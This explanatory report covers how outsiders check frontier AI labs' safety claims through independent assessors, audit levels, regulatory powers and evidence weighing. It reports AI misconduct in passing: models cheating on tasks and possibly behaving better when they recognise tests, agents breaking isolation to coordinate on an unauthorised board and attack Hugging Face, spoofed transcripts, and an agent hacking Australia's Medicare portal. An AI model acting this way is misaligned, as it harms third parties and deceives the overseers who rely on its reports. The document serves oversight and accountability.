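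Readers also need to know which product a result applies to. Brundage and colleagues note that a lab can change a product's filters, tools or built-in instructions without changing the underlying model, so a result from March may be wrong by April. Labs also run many models at once, including research versions and previews for business partners. Testers should record the date and version, and shouldn't extend a reassuring result to models they couldn't access.

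### Estimating what a lab doesn't publish

Outsiders can also draw conclusions from benchmark scores, prices and other public data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of capability, then tested how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The analysis needed no lab's permission, but public scores can't show how much of a speed-up comes from AI systems doing the lab's research.

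Estimates of hidden quantities are less reliable. Outsiders often want to know how much computing power went into training a model, partly because some laws apply only above a certain amount. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. If the lab publishes neither number, outsiders have to guess both. If their guess is three times too high for parameters and twice too high for tokens, their estimate of computing power will be six times too high.

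Several outsiders can also make the same mistake. Suppose a lab finds a way to train a much better model with little extra computing power, and keeps the method secret. Outsiders who assume the improvement required much more computing power will all overestimate how much the lab used, so averaging their estimates won't remove the error.

If the lab announced that the estimates were too high, the public could not check that claim either, but an assessor with access to the lab's computing records could.

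### Who assesses the labs, and on whose terms

The best-documented assessor is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews companies' risk reports. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's embedded programme, specialises in assessing whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access", and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which these institutes found problems that the developers then fixed.

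Most assessors have had much less access than this. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most had only the access ordinary customers have. Companies rarely let assessors repeat their work on updated systems, and some system cards mentioned outside assessors without naming them.

Money, scope, timing and publication rights vary by contract, and any of them can limit what an assessment shows. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessments and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still depends on the labs for access. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run tests. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

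That evaluation combined several kinds of work that readers tend to group together as "independent testing". METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It ran only a few tests of its own.

Repeating a company's tests can show whether the company reported the results accurately, but a badly designed test will produce the same misleading result when repeated. New tests can reveal behaviour that the company didn't look for. For example, METR found 19 cases of Claude Opus 4.6 cheating on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it used different software and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models. An assessor who reviews whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion may find a serious flaw without running any tests, but can judge only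 the evidence the company provides.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers could tell how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level includes all the access auditors get at the levels below it.

| Level | Systems examined | Governance records and interviews | What auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | One system, mostly through the kind of connection customers use | An organisation chart, some information on decisions about that system, and interviews with key staff about who reports to whom | Most of what the company tells them |
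| 2, moderate: months at least | One or more systems in greater depth, with samples of training and testing logs | Release checklists, decision records, past incidents, and interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| 3, high: several years | Every model, with continuous monitoring | Any decision, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
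| 4, very high: continuous | The above, plus the chips and tamper-evident records of their use | Short-notice inspections and interviews by several separate teams | Very little beyond the soundness of well-studied security methods |

Suppose a lab claims that its safety committee approved a model before release. A level 1 auditor could find out that the committee exists and whom it reports to, but would largely have to take the company's word for the approval. Level 2 is the first level at which auditors would routinely compare decision records with what staff say happened. A sample conclusion for that level is that auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

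In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading lab, so cost alone is a poor reason to refuse the lower levels.

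The paper described level 3 as very difficult at the time and level 4 as infeasible. To rule out a secret training run, level 3 auditors would need a reliable account of how all the company's chips had been used, and the methods for producing one are immature. Level 4 is meant to catch a rich, determined company that is trying to cheat. It would require evidence from the hardware itself and inspections like those countries use to verify arms control treaties. The paper gave early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4 if serious investment began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain.

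Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other assessors helped write the paper, so some of its authors could benefit if labs adopted the proposal. The paper also counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. The levels are still useful, because anyone can check which records and people an assessor had access to.

### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed that argument. The reviewers read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and asked Anthropic staff more than two dozen questions.

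The outside assessors agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found parts of the argument weak. Their main concern was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's artificial test scenarios as tests and behaved better in them than it otherwise would. They also thought Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own, because the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

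Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, even with some extra tools. But five had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them. The reviewers worried that the follow-up had pressured those five.

METR returned to the survey in May in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which dealt with the danger of AI taking over research. METR's March review had stated that all five respondents directly changed their answers, but Anthropic had since told METR that one of them never did. METR had taken this detail on trust and discovered the error only because it kept asking questions.

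A worse problem was that the survey's most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 respondents could have ticked that box while believing the chance was 40%, which is not very low. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening sentence that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR agreed partly because of its own tests, and partly because customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. An unreleased model has no record of customer use, so a reviewer would depend much more on the company's account.

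Assessments can also go out of date quickly. The May review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews, but it let METR tell people that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. Anthropic also revised the sabotage report in response to METR's first draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published a list of what it had withdrawn. Without such a list, readers see only the remaining objections and can't tell how much the company had to fix.

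Other objections disappeared for reasons that readers can't fully check. For instance, METR reduced the severity of one after Anthropic privately shared more results from an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic said its staff had reviewed those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, and METR was largely reassured.

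### The November 2026 assessment

METR got much deeper access later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

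The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its main measurement was 1.5 to 2.8 times. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) mentioned only the doubling.

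Readers can see little of the evidence behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

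METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second team with access to the same material could test that judgement without Anthropic publishing anything more.

The deeper access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of the company's August Risk Report put the research speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) explained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible", though it thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told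 readers more than "less than two". The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

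Not every 2026 review was this thorough. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the August report.

| METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 | Non-public evidence | What Anthropic could do to the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
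| Sabotage report, March | Unredacted report, internal critique, written answers | Veto or redact | A few details, through one rewording |
| Automated research, May | Supplementary document, survey questions, earlier material | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October | Internal Risk Report only | Veto or redact | Nothing |
| Speed of progress, November | Eleven weeks of access, internal data, about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

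Among the reviews discussed here, the most heavily redacted came from the assessors with the deepest access. An assessor who sees little confidential material has little to redact, so a review without redactions is not necessarily more open than one with many. Readers should therefore check what the assessor saw before judging a review by its redactions.

### Assurances and transcripts at OpenAI

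METR has also had to rely on OpenAI's statements. For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it used an "assurance checklist", a set of questions for OpenAI about matters that tests of the model couldn't settle. Sato, a METR employee, later wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted the checklist's wording and some of its details from the report, along with some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers still couldn't see exactly what assurances OpenAI had given, which makes it hard for anyone to show later that an answer was wrong. A dated list of the questions and answers, even with a few lines removed, would have been much more useful.

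After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment. According to figures from METR's August report given in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. No outsider could have learned this by testing a released product. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so even investigators with access to the logs need a way to check them against other system records.

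### The case for restricting access

Labs have real reasons to limit what assessors see and publish. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and that export controls may bar some foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An assessor who works with several labs could also carry one company's ideas to another.

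Assessors are targets for theft too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive, but a lab could reasonably ask about such incidents before sharing its training methods.

METR concluded that disclosing the five redacted passages in the sabotage report would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought the company could have released some information from one of them. METR's judgment is better evidence than the company's own assurance because METR had read the passages.

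Several proposals would allow deeper access without handing over copies of everything:

- Assessors can work at the company's offices or on monitored company laptops, as financial and legal advisers sometimes do before a merger.
- Only a few members of the assessing team might see the most sensitive material, under stricter confidentiality terms than their colleagues.
- Secure computing environments could let assessors run tests without copying the model and without the company watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a version of this, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.
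- The board could receive the full report while the public gets a redacted one.

Brundage and colleagues also want quick, independent mediation when a company and an auditor disagree about access. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do. This would give labs a much stronger reason to hand over damaging records, because at present a lab that withholds one may get a report that doesn't mention it.

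### What financial auditing got right and wrong

Financial auditors show that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records without publishing them. Their professional standards also distinguish honest errors from fraud, and limited reviews from full audits. AI assessors are only beginning to develop similar standards.

But companies usually pay their own auditors, which has contributed to some major failures. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. The paper recommends that AI auditors disclose their financial ties and limit their dependence on any one client, and that staff wait before moving between a lab and an auditor. At level 3, someone other than the lab would have to pay the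 auditor. A separate body would also inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Refusing payment, as METR did, deals with the most obvious conflict, but a lab can still end an assessor's access after an unwelcome report. An assessor that has built its staff and reputation around that access has a lot to lose. When the assessor is a large consultancy such as Accenture, outsiders should also ask how much other business it does with the lab or with the lab's products.

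METR's record gives some reassurance that an assessor can criticize a lab without losing access. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and by August METR staff were working inside the company with far more access than before. This one case doesn't show how another lab would react, or how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major release. Financial auditors are in a stronger position because the law requires listed companies to be audited, so a company that dismisses one auditor has to find another.

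Financial auditors also struggle with what Brundage and colleagues call an expectations gap. Many people think a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, when auditors promise much less. An AI audit at either of the two lower levels could easily miss a lab that was deliberately hiding something. Companies can widen the gap by quoting selectively. After the May review, Anthropic could have truthfully announced that METR agreed the risk was very low. A reporter who repeated this without opening the review would have missed METR's view that Anthropic's own evidence didn't establish that the risk was very low.

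## What regulators can compel, and what they learn from it

METR's staff saw only what Anthropic agreed to show them. A regulator with the right legal power doesn't need the company's agreement, but each power covers only some kinds of evidence.

| Power | What it can extract | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, written answers and access to the model | The European Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 |
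| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| State attorneys general | Documents and sworn testimony, if they suspect a breach of state law | Long established |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Documents and sworn testimony, if it suspects that someone misled investors | Long established |
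| Congressional subpoena | Documents and sworn testimony on almost anything Congress could legislate about | Long established, but the majority party usually controls it |

Suppose a lab announces that its safety committee approved a model before release, and an outsider doubts it. SB 53 would already have required the lab to publish a description of its review process, but not the committee's minutes. The European Commission could request the minutes if it needed them to judge whether the lab was obeying the AI Act. Only the last three powers in the table could compel the committee's chair to testify under oath.

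### The European Union

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access through the API that customers use or by other technical means, "including source code". The office can also evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisory panel.

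A company that refuses or misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. These powers apply to models that a company has put on the EU market, so a lab could argue that they don't cover a model it uses only internally. The Commission can also request documents without announcing it, so it may have made requests that were never reported.

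### California's ban on false statements

Most of SB 53's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained.

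The ban on false statements may be the most useful part for someone checking safety claims. It prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban could cover an interview or a blog post, because it isn't limited to official filings.

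California legislators softened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the State Assembly lists an exception for false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who misread a briefing and wrongly said that a committee had approved a model might therefore have a defence. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

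The ban could also lead companies to say less about risk. In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, someone argued that companies would be safest not talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible, and their silence would leave outsiders with fewer claims to check. But a lab that wants to reassure customers, investors and staff can't easily stop talking about safety.

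In an early dispute under the law, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the public could not tell whether an official with the power to see the records was examining them.

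### Prosecutors, securities regulators and Congress

State attorneys general and the SEC can investigate more deeply, but only when they suspect a violation. Lying about safety can be a securities offence, but only if the lie is important to investors and is connected to the buying or selling of shares, including shares in a private company. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC had sought internal communications from Altman as it examined whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The SEC rarely comments on open investigations and often says nothing when it closes one, so a report like this can remain unresolved for years.

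Congress can investigate the broadest range of subjects, and lying to a committee is a crime. But if a company ignores a subpoena, Congress usually depends on the Justice Department to prosecute or on a court to order compliance, and either can take a long time. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, so their committee chairs will control most subpoenas from January.

Most congressional questions come in letters, which companies can answer as they please. In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its pledge to spend 20% of its compute on safety. OpenAI replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The senators learned from this which reading of the pledge OpenAI now preferred. With a subpoena, Congress could have demanded the quarterly compute budgets, which would have shown whether OpenAI was meeting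 the pledge even on that reading.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the government in September. A minister later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened, in Australian time:

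- **19 June:** An internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally. It had found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
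- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the security flaw was real.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute had now heard about the breach, nine days after OpenAI's email.

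The email was fairly specific. OpenAI wrote that its model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to a public inbox, which probably made the matter seem less urgent than a call to a senior official would have.

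*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the delay. According to the headline, three other government systems may also have been compromised. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) also reports his criticism of OpenAI. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

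OpenAI took about 54 days to find the incident and another 29 days to tell the agency. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after that. OpenAI may have spent some of the 29 days checking what the agent had done, but the published dates don't show how long that took.

The deadlines below show whether any legal duty would have produced an earlier report, assuming OpenAI first had enough information on 12 August.

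| Duty | Would it have applied? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it wasn't yet in force | 15 August |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, because the agent was internal and caused no serious harm in Europe | "Without undue delay" |
| FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill | Arguably, if it had been law | 15 August |

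SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Another category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Information Age's timeline describes no such deception.

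Australian privacy law didn't fill the gap, because it requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. Here that was Services Australia, which hadn't noticed the break-in and so couldn't report it.

None of these duties would have required OpenAI to report earlier. Even under the strictest, the federal bill, the report would have gone confidentially to an American official, who would not have had to pass it on to Canberra. If labs had to notify victims within 72 hours of discovering an incident, Services Australia would have heard 26 days sooner. But no deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident. Only a duty to monitor agents while they are running, or to search the logs soon afterwards, could have done that.

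### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal proposal to require outside checks on labs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees that day, and lists no later action. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models.

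The bill would make the largest developers hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, both for models used internally and for those released.

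Compared with the assessments METR did by agreement, the verifier would have three important advantages:

- The company would have to provide "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information that the verifier reasonably needed.
- The verifier would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report.
- The government and the company would receive the report at the same moment, at least every six months, so the company couldn't edit it first.

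Developers in the next smaller size category would face a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. They could restrict auditors' note-taking and require auditors to read documents on site, but would have to publish the audit report with redactions and a summary.

The bill's incident rules are also tougher than California's. A company would have to report "loss of control" of a model even if no one was injured, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control of an agent that was carrying out its research task by illegal means. Each day of a violation would count separately, with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a report 26 days late could cost the company up to $26 million.

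But the federal bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements. Its transparency section forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in the report it publishes with a model. The rule doesn't cover executives' interviews and blog posts. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. If the bill displaced SB 53's ban on false statements, outsiders would gain better-informed auditors but might lose the rule that covers what executives say in public. General laws against fraud and deceptive advertising would still apply.

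In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Trahan (2026) said on 1 December that she was updating the bill. The new version would embed evaluators in the largest labs, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model. The near-miss requirement would make it harder to argue that a break-in like the Medicare one fell outside the rules.

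Congress will almost certainly not pass the current bill before it lapses in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to start again. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts that a stronger bill, with narrower limits on state law, will pass in the first few months of 2027. President Trump would still have to sign it, or enough Republicans would have to help override his veto.

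### What regulators still can't see

Much of what regulators receive is the company's own description of events. The text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A company could meet those requirements truthfully in a paragraph and leave out the messages in which staff had warned of the problem. For risks from internal use, the state receives a summary of the company's assessment, and the federal bill would also require a summary. Brundage and colleagues point out that published information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, and a regulator who reads only summaries has much the same problem.

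Knowing what to ask for requires expertise, and most of the people who have it work at the labs. Brundage and colleagues would rely partly on private auditors because they doubt that governments alone can provide enough technical skill, capacity and speed. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) are more optimistic about the supply of people. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, they argue that METR, Apollo Research, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise, but that no system requires independent checks. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that backs the FRONTIER Act, and would like a market for such checks to exist. Several outside groups can do this work, but it is much less certain that they have enough staff to examine every large lab continuously, given that one eleven-week assessment took two and a half full-time people.

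Freedman and Hadfield also wrote that the public knew about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies had disclosed them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. The first claim needs a small qualification, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. But the Medicare case, which became public six weeks later, fits their argument well, because neither the regulator nor the victim knew there was anything to ask about.

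SB 53 requires companies to submit incident reports and internal-risk summaries but exempts both from California's public records law. Companies would probably write much less in them if competitors or hackers could read them. As a result, a state official may hold a document that contradicts a company's public claim, and a journalist cannot get it through a records request.

These procedures can also be slow compared with the pace of the technology. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to hand over information about their partnerships. It published a staff report on the partnerships almost a year later. A similar inquiry into one model's safety might finish after the lab had replaced the model several times.

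### Do compulsory records change what people say?

People may write differently if they expect a regulator to read their messages. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes. Members generally believed that no full record survived, but staff had kept transcripts going back to 1976. This came out in October 1993 under pressure from Congress, and the Fed then agreed to publish transcripts after about five years. Economists could therefore compare what members said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

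In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member voiced disagreement with chairman Alan Greenspan's interest-rate proposal. They found that members became less willing to do so after the change. Votes alone would not have shown most of the disagreement. In an earlier paper on the same period, Meade found that members disagreed in about 30% of cases during the discussion but formally dissented in about 7.5% of votes.

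In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found a benefit to publication as well. They used software to sort the discussion at 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into 40 topics. Many other things changed over those years, so they compared newer members with experienced ones. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more to gain from impressing future readers.

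It seems to have made the newer members better prepared and more cautious. They covered more topics and used more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they said less, raised fewer topics and stayed closer to the topics Greenspan raised. The researchers also measured how much others later took up each member's topics. Newer members became more influential on this measure, which suggested to the researchers that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

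Both papers study the same committee and the same change, so they are not independent tests. The effect could also be stronger or weaker among lab staff. Regulators usually keep a lab's records confidential, so staff are less likely to be embarrassed than Fed officials, but a careless message could support a fine or a lawsuit. Staff can also move a conversation to a phone call much more easily than Fed officials can move a formal committee meeting.

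If lab staff react as the Fed's members did, compulsory records will bring more thorough test reports and fewer written objections. An investigator who sees disagreement fade from committee papers after a new reporting law therefore can't conclude that the staff have come to agree, and interviews become more important. SB 53 helps a little by protecting some employees who tell the authorities that their company has failed to report an incident or has made a false statement, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

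### Using what regulators release

When the Australian government published its side of the correspondence, journalists learned the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident internally and when officials first looked at its email. The documents also showed that the government caused some of the delay, which no one could have learned from its complaints about OpenAI. A researcher who wants records about an American lab should therefore consider where else it has dealt with officials, because another country's parliament or freedom-of-information law may produce documents that California would keep secret.

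Legal duties also let reporters ask questions with definite answers. A reporter can ask whether and when a company reported an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, rather than whether the incident was serious, which the company can answer with vague reassurance. A materially false public answer about how the company handled a catastrophic risk could itself violate SB 53. If the company says it had no duty to report, the reporter can ask which part of the law's definition the incident didn't meet. A refusal to answer shows little, since a cautious lawyer might advise it whether or not the company had followed the law.

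Published frameworks and model reports are worth comparing with later disclosures. An incident that surfaces in September may contradict what the company said about its monitoring in July. A reporter can't compel the company to release its monitoring records, but can send the July statement and the account of the incident to the attorney general's office, which may be able to compel their release.

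From January 2027, California must also publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Because there are so few frontier labs, a reporter may be able to match an entry to a known event if the report is detailed enough. Reporters would learn very little from a count of zero. Based on the facts published so far, the Medicare breach probably wouldn't be in the report.

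## Weighing the sources together

An outsider who has tried all these routes may find that an executive says a safety review took place, three insiders say it didn't, and the company won't produce the minutes. Counting witnesses isn't enough to settle the question, because three insiders' accounts can be worth no more than one, depending on how they know. The missing minutes can also be anything from strong evidence to almost none.

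### When agreement adds nothing

Triangulation works because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Suppose two people try to recall which weekday a meeting fell on. Each gets it wrong one time in five, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other four weekdays. If they have never discussed the meeting, they will agree on the right day 64% of the time and on the same wrong day only 1% of the time. If one instead repeats the other's answer, they will always agree, but both will be wrong 20% of the time.

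News reports often share an origin in this way. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described Murati's testimony about Altman and the legal department, and credited The Verge, where Peters had reported the same exchange. The two articles therefore provide only one account of what happened in the courtroom.

Reports written separately can expose each other's errors. Khaleej Times reported that Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government reported that she recalled Musk "creating chaos". A September 2022 document suggests that Khaleej Times named the right person. In it, Murati complained to Altman that "constant panic" about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", as Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

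People who know something first-hand may still share a reason to describe it the same way. A lab's chief executive, its largest investor and an engineer with shares may all call a release safe, but each of them would lose money by saying otherwise. Agreement is stronger evidence when people wanted different outcomes. Toner voted to dismiss Altman and Murati wanted him to stay, yet both questioned his honesty in sworn testimony. Their accounts weren't fully independent, though, because some of what Toner knew came from Murati.

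Sources can also lack the same information. More than 700 OpenAI employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever testified that before sending the directors his memo about Altman, he had shown it to nobody else at the company, except probably Murati. Nearly all the signatories therefore judged the dismissal without having seen the evidence in the memo, so 700 signatures gave little more evidence than one would have about whether the accusations were true.

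To catch these problems, an outsider can ask every source "How do you know?" and follow the answers back to the people who saw or heard the event. The number of these witnesses matters more than the number of sources.

### What a true claim should leave behind

Researchers who use process tracing classify evidence by how much a single piece can prove. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, set out the named categories in a 1997 guide to research methods. They depend on whether the evidence would have to exist if the claim were true, and whether it could exist if the claim were false.

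A lab may claim that it completed its safety review before releasing a model. If the lab's software creates a dated entry for every review, a completed review must have left one. Looking for that entry is a **hoop test**, meaning a test the claim must pass to remain credible. A missing entry nearly refutes the claim, but finding one is much weaker evidence for it, because staff can open an entry and never finish the review.

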